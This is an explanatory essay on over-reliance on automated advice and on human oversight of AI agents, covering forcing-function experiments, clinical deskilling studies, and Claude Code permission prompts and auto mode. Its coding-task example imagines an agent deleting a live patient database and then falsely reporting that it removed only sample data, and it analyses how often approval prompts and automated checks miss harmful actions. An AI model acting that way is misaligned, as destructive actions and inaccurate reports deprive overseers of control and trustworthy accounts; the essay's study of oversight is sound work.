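Near misses provide some of the missing evidence. In January 2001, two Japan Airlines jets almost collided after one crew followed a controller's instruction to descend despite a TCAS advisory to climb. The pilots avoided a collision at the last moment, but about 100 people were injured. The conflict between the two sources of advice was therefore known about 17 months before it first led to deaths, at Überlingen.

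Records of ordinary use can reveal problems before they cause an accident. Uber already had such records, because the cameras in its cars filmed every trip. Supervisors could have watched a random sample of the videos, seen how often operators looked away, and acted on it.

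## Procedures that make operators check

A law firm can catch citations invented by a chatbot by having a colleague find every cited case before a brief goes to court. Procedures like this change what people must do before they act on a system's output and explanation, without changing either.

Many of these procedures are cognitive forcing functions, which interrupt a person's quick judgement at the moment of decision and make them think about the case. Doctors used checklists and diagnostic time-outs for this purpose long before Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos applied the idea to AI advice in *To Trust or to Think* (2021). Buçinca and her colleagues suspect that people rarely examine each recommendation and its explanation, and mostly follow a general rule about whether the system is any good.

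### Six procedures

A hospital that wants its nurses to check the risk score before acting on it could require each nurse to estimate the risk herself first. She examines the patient and enters her estimate, then sees the score and keeps or changes her estimate. The score can't influence what she looks for when she examines the patient, because she hasn't seen it yet.

The hospital could instead show the score 30 seconds after the patient's record opens, in the hope that the nurse will form an opinion while she waits. She would not have to, and on a busy ward she would probably use the time for something else.

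If the score appears only on request, the nurse reads the record and clicks a button when she wants advice. People sometimes resist advice they didn't ask for, especially when it contradicts them, and a button avoids this. But it works poorly for warnings, because a nurse who thinks a patient is well has no reason to click.

The hospital could also ask the nurse to justify accepting a low score by first entering a finding that supports it, such as a breathing rate she has just counted. Prescribing software often asks doctors for a reason when they override an alert but not when they comply, which makes agreeing easier. If the form allows "agree with score" as a reason, busy staff will soon enter only that, much as people click through permission prompts.

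For a second opinion, another nurse assesses the patient without seeing the score or her colleague's answer, and the two then compare answers. Suppose each nurse catches 60 per cent of the system's mistakes. If their misses were unrelated, both would miss 0.4 × 0.4, or 16 per cent. But some mistakes are harder to spot. If each nurse catches 90 per cent of the easier half and 30 per cent of the harder half, both miss 1 per cent of the easy mistakes and 49 per cent of the hard ones, which is 25 per cent overall. A second nurse who already knows the score and her colleague's answer would probably add less.

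Training with planted errors takes place before the nurse uses the system. The trainer mixes wrong scores into recorded cases, the nurse decides which scores to accept, and the trainer then shows her the mistakes she missed and what would have revealed them. The cases must include plenty of correct scores, or she will learn to reject everything. Bahner, Hüper and Manzey (2008), in *Misuse of automated decision aids*, tested such training with 24 people who used a fault-finding aid in a simulated control task. Experiencing the aid's failures in training made people check its advice more thoroughly, but still not completely.

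### The meal experiment

Buçinca and colleagues tested three of these procedures with 199 people recruited online. Participants looked at photos of meals, picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrate, and chose a replacement that had less but tasted similar. A simulated AI listed the ingredients it recognised and suggested replacements, with figures for carbohydrate and flavour. For a quarter of the meals, it failed to recognise the main source of carbohydrate and suggested replacing something else.

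Participants worked without AI, saw its advice and explanation at once, or used one of three forcing designs. These designs required them to answer before seeing the advice, wait 30 seconds for it, or click to see it. The table shows what participants did on the meals the AI got wrong.

| | No AI | Advice at once | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removed the right ingredient | 49% | 8% | 27% |
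| Removed the ingredient the AI wrongly named | Does not apply | 64% | 48% |
| Got the whole decision right | 18% | 3% | 9% |
| Followed the AI's whole suggestion | Does not apply | 30% | 26% |

The difference in the last row could easily be due to chance, but the other differences between the two groups with AI were significant. Bad advice led people to choose the right ingredient less often. Forcing recovered almost half of those lost right answers, but people would still have done better on those meals without AI.

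Forcing made no difference overall, with participants removing the right ingredient 57 per cent of the time with it and 56 per cent without it. These averages imply that forcing lowered accuracy on the meals the AI got right, from roughly 72 to 67 per cent. A hospital that adopted such a procedure would prevent some mistakes and cause others, and would need to know which do more harm.

Buçinca and colleagues conclude that people gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced over-reliance most. Their evidence is mainly correlational. The more people liked or trusted a design, the worse they tended to do when the AI was wrong. However, when people rated on a five-point scale how much they wanted to use the system often, the averages did not differ significantly (3.62 with the forcing designs and 3.78 with immediate advice). People did find the forcing designs significantly more complex.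 The three forcing designs did not differ significantly in ratings or results, so a hospital can't use the study to choose among them.

People who enjoy demanding mental work also gained more from forcing. It raised their share of fully correct decisions after bad advice from 2 to 11 per cent. Among other people, the share rose from 3 to 6 per cent, which could be due to chance.

### When answering first backfired

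Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Trust is the Same*, tested only the requirement to answer first. They recruited 300 people and analysed the results of 298. Participants imagined working in a university's student support office and predicted whether each of 15 students would graduate or drop out. A simulated AI gave the wrong answer for four of the students. About half of the participants saw its advice at once, and the others had to give their own answer first.

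Spillner and colleagues write in their summary that they found no evidence that answering first reduced over-reliance, but in their introduction they write that it increased over-reliance. The data support the stronger statement in the introduction. In their statistical model, the coefficient for answering first is 0.46 (p = 0.001), so the odds of agreeing with wrong advice were about 1.6 times as high when people answered first (e^0.46 ≈ 1.58).

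They suggest that people who had already worked on a case were more open to the AI's advice on it. But the question had only two possible answers, so the measure also counts people who had made the same mistake as the AI before they saw any advice. Four students are also a narrow basis for conclusions about errors in general.

In Chen, Luo and Sra (2025), *Engaging with AI*, committing to an answer first did not make participants more selective about which AI advice to follow. The 108 participants each answered 20 questions about meal planning for people with diabetes, first alone and then with the AI's suggestion. When their own answer was right and the AI was wrong, they gave up the right answer in 94 of 203 cases (46 per cent). When they were wrong and the AI was right, they corrected themselves in 200 of 481 cases (42 per cent).

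Participants then looked at each question a third time with one of six aids, which Chen and colleagues assigned to 18 people each:

- a written explanation;
- a visual explanation;
- confidence levels for the AI and for the participant;
- a request to state their own confidence and estimate the AI's;
- questions from the AI that prompted them to reflect;
- a chart comparing their past performance with the AI's.

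Only the confidence levels improved accuracy according to both the summary and the detailed results (p = 0.004). In their summary, Chen and colleagues also say the performance chart improved accuracy, but its p-value in the detailed results is 0.092. They mix up the labels of the written and visual explanations, so it is unclear which of the two helped.

The request for confidence estimates and the reflective questions come closest to asking for a reason. Neither improved accuracy significantly (p = 0.67 and 0.30), and participants found both harder to use and less useful than the written explanation. With 18 people per aid, the study could have missed a moderate benefit. Some of the gain with confidence levels may also have come from participants seeing the same question a third time.

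### Why the results differ

Among the studies of appropriate reliance that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, various interventions helped in seven, did harm in five and had no clear effect in six.

Forcing people to think helps only when they are able to work out the answer, and on a hard task most people will still not find it. In the meal experiment, people working alone found the right ingredient on 49 per cent of the meals that the AI got wrong, and forcing recovered 19 percentage points. They got the whole decision right on only 18 per cent of those meals, and forcing recovered six points.

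Forcing operators to check can achieve more when they know the domain well. In 2023, Dratsch and colleagues gave 27 radiologists mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. When the suggestions were deliberately wrong, the share of correct readings fell from about 80 to 20 per cent among the least experienced, and from about 82 to 46 per cent among the most experienced. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a small simulation with radiology residents, also found much less automation bias in those with more training (odds ratio 0.09). A hospital should therefore expect forced checks to help new staff less, even though they are most likely to follow bad advice.

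It also matters whether the case contains evidence that the advice is wrong. Anyone who looked closely at the meal photos might have spotted the ingredient that the AI had missed. Participants who doubted the AI's prediction of whether a student would drop out had little to check it against, because the outcome depends partly on things that haven't happened yet. Participants may also have had little to check against in a study cited in *AI Watchdog* (2026), in which three forcing procedures failed to reduce the influence of AI recommendations on 373 people's decisions about psychiatric patients' risk of violence. By contrast, veterinary radiologists in a study cited by Spillner and colleagues could examine the images themselves, and they agreed with an AI less often if they had answered first.

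Answering independently also takes time. Spillner's participants needed 16.4 minutes on average when they answered first and 13.8 minutes when they did not, a difference of about ten seconds per student. Ten seconds on each of 200 alerts would take about half an hour out of a nurse's shift, and a careful examination takes far longer than ten seconds. In the cost-of-checking model described earlier, a forcing procedure makes the check compulsory without reducing the time or effort it takes, so staff who are short of time may comply without really checking. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) also warns that too much interruption can increase mental load and reduce performance. In an emergency, there may be no time for an independent answer. The crews over Überlingen had 36 seconds, and a 30-second delay would have used up most of that.

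Spillner and colleagues propose requiring operators to give a first answer only when the system's confidence is low. The confidence scores of the hypothetical System B described earlier split its outputs into a reliable half and a doubtful half. Requiring a first answer only for the doubtful half would cover 25 of the 30 mistakes with half the extra work. It would not cover the five confident mistakes, so a hospital would need another way to catch them.

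### Keeping the skill to check

All of these procedures rely on the operator still being able to do the task without the system. This ability can be tested in colonoscopy, where a doctor examines the large bowel with a camera and removes adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI systems can mark suspicious spots on the screen. The adenoma detection rate is the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma.

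Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that introduced an AI system for colonoscopy in late 2021. The centres then used the system on some days and switched it off on others. The researchers compared examinations done without AI in the roughly three months before and after its introduction. The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies and averaged almost 28 years of experience.

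The adenoma detection rate without AI fell from 28.4 per cent (226 of 795 examinations) to 22.4 per cent (145 of 648), a fall of 6.0 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). After adjustment for patients' age and sex, the odds of finding an adenoma were 31 per cent lower than before.

This does not show that AI caused the fall, because nobody randomly assigned doctors to use it, and other things changed at the same time. Poland suspended its screening programme in January 2022, so the centres took more patients from their waiting lists, and the number of examinations rose from 795 to 1,382. Venet Osmani, an expert quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), points out that the heavier workload alone could have lowered detection. He also doubts that such experienced doctors could lose a skill in three months, and suggests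 that they may have changed their habits instead. Budzyń and colleagues add that the rate fell most in the centres where it had been highest, as it would if those earlier rates had been high by chance.

Even when doctors used the AI system, they found adenomas in 25.3 per cent of examinations, down from 28.4 per cent before they had it. In randomised trials, however, such systems raised detection by about eight percentage points on average. The later patients may have had fewer adenomas to find, or the doctors may have searched less carefully whether the system was on or off.

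A newer study found no loss of skill. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period of using AI. It counted the examinations in which the doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
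|---|---|---|---|
| Seven less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Neither group's rate after AI differed significantly from its rate before. But the estimate for the experienced doctors is compatible with a fall to about 23 per cent, and the less experienced doctors had more than a year's extra practice by the last phase, which could have hidden a loss. The Norwegian doctors had stopped using the system, whereas the Polish doctors were still using it on other days. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any effect may fade once doctors stop using the AI. That would suggest a temporary habit of looking less carefully, which could still lead a doctor to miss an adenoma that the system has also missed.

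There is little direct evidence of skill loss. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, found only the Polish study, which Budzyń and colleagues have since described as hypothesis-generating. In a letter, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) argue that it is not harmful in itself for doctors to practise one part of a task less and attend to others, but that it becomes unsafe if nobody preserves the skills needed when the system is absent or wrong. They recommend scheduled periods with the AI switched off, in routine work or simulation, and separate audits of performance with and without it. These would be sensible precautions on a ward too, because a nurse who rarely assesses patients without the score will make a less reliable first assessment to compare with it.

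### What a deployer can measure in service

A procedure that worked in an experiment may not work on a hospital's wards. Most systems can record how often staff override them, but the rate alone means little. If two wards each receive 1,000 scores, of which 50 are wrong, and each ward overrides 40, their override rates are the same even if one ward overrode only wrong scores and the other only correct ones.

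| | Ward A | Ward B |
|---|---|---|
| Overrides | 40 | 40 |
| Overrides that were right | 30 | 5 |
| Overrides that were wrong | 10 | 35 |
| Wrong scores caught | 30 of 50 (60%) | 5 of 50 (10%) |
| Correct scores rejected | 10 of 950 (1.1%) | 35 of 950 (3.7%) |

Both wards have an override rate of 4 per cent, but Ward B would do better if it never overrode the score. The hospital can find this out only by checking what happened to the patients. It must also check scores that nurses accepted, because reviewing only the overrides would not reveal the 20 mistakes that Ward A missed. Sampling is unlikely to find many of these mistakes, since a random sample of 200 accepted scores from Ward A would include only about four.

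Planted errors provide more data. Airport security services already use them. Software inserts images of weapons into X-rays of real bags, records whether the screener reports them, and then tells the screener that the weapons were not real. A hospital could put wrong scores into recorded cases, so that no patient is at risk. If nurses catch 30 of 50 planted errors, the detection rate is 60 per cent, give or take 14 points. With a sample this small, the hospital could notice a large decline from one year to the next, but a fall to 50 per cent could be chance. The planted errors should be rare and resemble the system's real ones, because nurses who expect a test will check more carefully than usual.

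Time per case is the easiest measure to collect. If reading a patient's record takes at least 30 seconds, a nurse who accepts a score after four seconds has not checked it against the record. A long time is much weaker evidence that she did check, since she may have been called away. Spillner's participants spent longer when they answered before seeing the advice, but still agreed with more of the wrong advice.

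Spillner and colleagues suggest using the two-step procedure to study how people and a system work together, and showing the advice immediately in regular use. For one week in every ten, a hospital could require nurses to answer before seeing the score. It could then count how often nurses corrected a mistake after seeing the score, and how often they changed a right answer to a wrong one.

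## Approving the actions of AI agents

An AI agent is a system, usually built on a language model, that carries out a task through software tools, for example by running commands, changing files or sending messages. A nurse who uses a risk score judges one number at a time, and the score does not affect the patient until someone acts on it. An agent takes actions itself, and its operator has to judge a sequence of them, often from a summary that the agent wrote.

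Some of these actions cannot be undone. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined nearly a million tool actions by agents built on its Claude models, and 0.8 per cent appeared irreversible. The figure is rough because Claude classified the actions and could see only part of each customer's system. At that rate, an agent that takes 200 actions a day would take one or two irreversible ones. Nearly half of the actions were in software engineering, which is also the source of most of the data on operators.

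### One coding task

Suppose an engineer at the company that makes the hospital's risk score asks an agent to fix a fault in the software, which treats a missing breathing rate as zero. The agent plans to correct the calculation, test it on sample patients and then delete the sample records. Before the agent runs a command, the engineer sees it in a permission prompt and must approve or reject it. The agent has confused two similar names, so its delete command would erase the live patient database.

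| Stage | What the engineer can check | What she could miss |
|---|---|---|
| Plan | Whether the agent has understood the fault, and which steps are risky | That the agent will later pick the wrong database |
| Permission prompt | The exact command | What the command will do |
| Action | Changes to the code, because version control keeps every earlier version | Changes elsewhere, such as deleted records |
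| Log | The commands that ran and the responses to them | One wrong command among hundreds |
| Summary | Whether the reported result matches her request | Anything the agent left out or got wrong |
| Review | The new code and the test results | Damage outside the code |

The prompt is her last chance to prevent the deletion, but it shows only a command to delete all records from a database named, say, "riskdb_2". She would have to know or look up what that database contains to see the mistake. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a similar case, adapted from the company's incident log. A user told an agent to "cancel my job", and the agent chose the job with the most similar name and tried to delete it. A prompt giving that job's name would have been accurate, but the user would still have needed to check whose job it was.

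After the deletion, the agent might report that it has fixed the fault, passed the tests and removed the sample data. The last claim is false, but nothing in the agent's own work contradicts it. A language model's summary of its actions can be unfaithful in the same ways as its written reasoning. If separate software recorded the commands, the engineer can compare the summary with the log, but she is unlikely to do so when the agent reports success.

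### What users do with permission prompts

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, originally asked for approval before every file change and shell command, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*. Users accepted 93 per cent of the prompts in an early count. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) puts the figure at 97 per cent, which suggests that many users approve by reflex. It also reports that users rejected 39 per cent of the plans Claude Code showed them.

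The approval rate alone, like the override rates of the two wards, does not prove over-reliance. If one action in 1,000 is harmful, a perfect operator would approve 99.9 per cent of prompts. Users may also reject a plan because they prefer another approach, so the higher rejection rate for plans may not mean that users read plans more carefully.

Anthropic's experiment is better evidence. An outside company had 1,053 paid testers do coding work with the agent, and replaced one approval prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 per cent, rejected it. They rejected about 17 per cent of the dangerous commands early in a session, but about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts.

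The testers worked in a test environment where none of their own projects were at risk, so they may have been less careful than ordinary users. The published account does not specify whether the timing of the dangerous prompt was randomized, so the decline within a session might partly reflect differences between the testers who saw it early and those who saw it late. Anthropic also had an interest in the result, because it used the study to justify replacing most prompts with an automated check.

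According to Anthropic, 62 per cent of users had already stopped some or all permission prompts, either by using a mode that bypasses permission checks or by clicking "don't ask again" for shell commands. A quarter of interactive sessions started in the bypass mode.

### Approval or monitoring

As users gain experience, they more often approve all of the agent's actions automatically, but they also interrupt it more often. In Anthropic's February data, people with fewer than 50 sessions did so in about 20 per cent of sessions, and people with around 750 sessions used automatic approval in over 40 per cent. New users interrupted the agent in 5 per cent of turns and experienced users in about 9 per cent, where a turn is the agent's work from when it starts until it next stops.

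Anthropic interprets this as a move from approving each action to monitoring the agent and stepping in when necessary. If users had stopped paying attention, we would expect fewer interruptions. But interruptions would increase somewhat even if users were no more watchful, because with the prompts off, they can no longer stop the agent by rejecting one. Anthropic adds that experienced users may take on harder tasks. People who dislike working with the agent may also give up before their 750th session, which would leave the more trusting users in the experienced group.

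Users interrupt agents for different reasons. In a sample of 500,000 interruptions, 32 per cent were to supply missing technical context or corrections, and another 17 per cent were because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Claude classified the reasons, and the published categories don't show how many interruptions prevented harm.

Monitoring works better for some mistakes than for others. An engineer who sees the agent rewriting the wrong part of the program can stop it and restore the old version, but she can't interrupt a delete command that finishes in under a second. She may also not be watching, since the longest 0.1% of turns lasted more than 45 minutes. Turning off approval prompts could be sensible for changes to code but over-reliance for deletions from a database. A deployer could test this by planting errors in practice tasks, with and without prompts.

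### One harmful action in five days

Anthropic says that approval prompts can require dozens or hundreds of security decisions a day. If an operator gets 200 prompts a day and one action in 1,000 is harmful, a harmful action would appear on average once every five working days. The chance of seeing none in five days would be 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or 37 per cent. Claude Code users average 20 hours a week with the tool, according to Anthropic. In a four-hour day, 200 prompts would mean one every 72 seconds.

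At the testers' average rate, this operator would stop one harmful action about every 37 working days and approve about six others in the meantime.

Reading each prompt carefully may not seem worth the effort. Under the cost-of-checking model described earlier, if one action in 1,000 is harmful and a check has an 80 per cent chance of revealing it, checking is worthwhile only when the harm would be more than 1,250 times as great as the effort of the check (1 / (0.001 × 0.8) = 1,250). A ten-second check is then worthwhile only if the harm would take more than about three and a half hours to repair. A wrong edit to a file rarely does that much harm, but losing a patient database does far more, and the prompts for the two actions can look equally routine.

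Experiments on visual search suggest that people miss rare events even when they try to look carefully. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* reports that when Wolfe and colleagues asked people to find targets in pictures, the share of targets missed rose from 7 to 30 per cent as the share of pictures with a target fell from 50 to 1 per cent. Trained radiologists and airport screeners are also susceptible, according to *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) puts the share of real targets in cancer screening and baggage checks at well below 1 per cent, so a rate of one in 1,000 is not unusual for such work.

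People may miss rare targets because they stop searching too soon, or because they need stronger evidence before responding to something they seldom see. *Activation thresholds, not quitting thresholds, account for the low prevalence effect* argues that early stopping does not explain the misses in moving displays. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) tested 60 people on searches where targets appeared in 10 or 50 per cent of trials, and attribute the misses mainly to mind wandering. All three explanations could apply to approval prompts. An operator might read only the first words of a command, assume that an unusual one is harmless, or click while thinking about the next task.

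The low-prevalence effect is hard to remove. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that Wolfe and colleagues tried seven remedies, including having people search in pairs and making them respond more slowly. Only bursts of frequent targets with feedback helped people find more of the rare ones, but the bursts also caused more false alarms. A compulsory pause before each approval, like some of the forced checks tested with AI advice, might therefore achieve little.

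A permission prompt stays on the screen until the operator answers it. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* distinguishes medical images, which stay on the screen until the reader moves on, from vigilance experiments, in which people look out for brief signals. Monitoring a running agent is more like a vigilance experiment, because the commands scroll past. Switching from approval to monitoring saves clicks, but harmful actions remain just as rare and become easier to miss.

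### Perceived and measured speed

Operators accept these risks largely because they expect agents to save time, but they can misjudge how much. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems. Sixteen experienced developers completed 246 tasks in software projects they knew well, with each task randomly assigned to allow or prohibit the use of AI. The developers took 19 per cent longer when they could use AI, although they had expected it to cut their time by 24 per cent and afterwards believed that it had cut it by 20 per cent.

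The trial used tools from early 2025, so the slowdown is now mainly of historical interest. In a second trial, which began that August, METR (2026) found that ten of the original developers took 18 per cent less time with AI, and 47 new ones took 4 per cent less. Both confidence intervals extended to a 9 per cent slowdown. METR considers the results unreliable because many developers refused to work without AI or did not submit the tasks they expected it to help with most. The true gain was therefore probably larger.

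Other estimates are higher but less direct. A METR (2026) analysis of 5,305 session transcripts from seven of its technical staff used a language model to estimate how long their tasks would have taken without AI. The estimates ranged from about 1.5 to 13 times as long as with AI. In a METR (2026) survey of 349 technical workers, the median respondent reported working three times as fast, while median estimates of how much the value of their work increased ranged from 1.4 to 2 times. METR's staff reported the smallest increases in value, possibly because they knew about the first trial.

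Coding agents have improved since then, but people have not necessarily become better at judging the time saved. To METR's knowledge, only the first trial had compared perceived and measured gains in the same people. These studies also cover the person using the AI, but some of the extra work may fall to the colleague who reviews the result.

### Reviewing twice as much code

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed a software company whose technology chief set a target in June 2025 of doubling output with AI. Output was measured by the number of pull requests, which are proposed changes to shared code that colleagues can review before they take effect. The data covered 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

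Pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. The company as a whole produced 3.1 times as many pull requests but had only 1.5 times as many reviewers, so the load on each reviewer roughly doubled.

| Share of pull requests with | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A written comment from a human reviewer | about 39% | about 21% |
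| An automated AI review | about 19% | about 84% |

If these shares cover the same months as the growth in volume, then for every 100 pull requests at the start there were 310 at the end. The number with a written comment rose from about 39 to 65, so people did more substantive reviewing. But the number that no human reviewed rose from about 11 to 99.

The share of pull requests that reversed earlier changes did not rise, and He and colleagues found no sign of a sudden drop in quality. They warn that such measures miss many defects and maintenance problems. A silent approval is also ambiguous, because the reviewer may have read the code and found nothing to criticise. The study covers a single company with unlimited AI budgets. The changes in review are company-wide trends, so other causes may have contributed to them.

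In the survey *The Fast and Spurious* (2025), 84.3 per cent of frequent AI users said that AI had not reduced the time they spent on code reviews. Practitioners quoted in *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) say AI-written code is hard to review because it looks polished, which lowers reviewers' attention, and because no human author can explain why the code is as it is. These are opinions, but one finding by He and colleagues is consistent with them. Pull requests labelled as AI-written took about 20 per cent longer from the first human review to acceptance than others by the same author in the same month, after adjustment for size.

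For the risk score, a reviewer could check whether the new calculation solves the right problem by comparing it with the engineer's original request. The agent's summary is a poor substitute, because an agent that misunderstood the fault would also describe it incorrectly.

### Fewer prompts and safer actions

Software can ask for approval only when an action could have serious consequences. In Claude Code's "auto mode", changes to files inside the project go ahead without a prompt because the user can review them in version control. A separate model checks riskier actions and blocks those that seem harmful or go beyond what the user authorised. If an action is blocked, the agent tries another approach or asks the user. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, the user has to approve actions by hand. Anthropic made auto mode the default for individual and team plans in August 2026,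 and announced in October that it would extend it to most of its Claude apps.

In Anthropic's earlier tests, the check wrongly blocked 0.4 per cent of harmless actions and missed 17 per cent of 52 real actions that went beyond what users had authorised. With so few cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be from 9 to 30 per cent. If the software instead prompted the operator whenever the check flagged an action, 200 actions a day would produce about 0.8 false alarms and 0.17 true ones. The operator would get about one prompt a day, and one in six would concern a harmful action instead of one in 1,000. If the operator then rejected every harmful action the check flagged, one harmful action would go ahead about every 29 working days, compared with about every six at the testers' rate.

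This remedy has been only partly compared with ordinary prompts. Anthropic's automated check blocked 89 per cent of the dangerous commands shown to the 1,053 testers. The testers caught only six of the 116 that it missed. In a separate analysis of real sessions that Anthropic's safety system had flagged, serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3 per cent of sessions with manual approval and 2.4 per cent of those in auto mode. Users chose their own mode and a model graded the harm, so the gap may have other causes. Neither comparison shows whether people read prompts more carefully when they get only one a day. That matters because Anthropic still recommends that users review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

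Anthropic's reports give no comparable user results for the other remedies, but the database example illustrates what each could do. A preview would show the engineer that the command will delete 41,206 patient records from the live system, so she could recognise the mistake without looking up the name. As in EASA's landing gear example, she needs this information before the action. However, software can preview only the effects it can predict, and a preview that appears 200 times a day would soon become as routine as the prompts.

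Reversible steps would give her more time. The software could move deleted records to a holding area for 30 days, so she could restore them once a ward reported missing scores. She couldn't take back a sent email or a leaked password this way, and someone would still have to notice the damage within the 30 days.

A summary linked to the log would let her click on "removed the sample data" and see the command, the database and the number of records. This would make a false statement easier to detect, but only after the deletion. She also needs a way to see actions that the summary leaves out, for example through an automatic list of everything the agent deleted or sent.

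If the agent's account had permission to access only the sample database, the deletion of the live one would fail even if she approved it. Anthropic describes isolating an agent like this as safe but laborious, because someone has to configure each new capability. Users may remove limits they find inconvenient, as many did with the prompts, so the company would do better to keep control of the live database's permissions itself.
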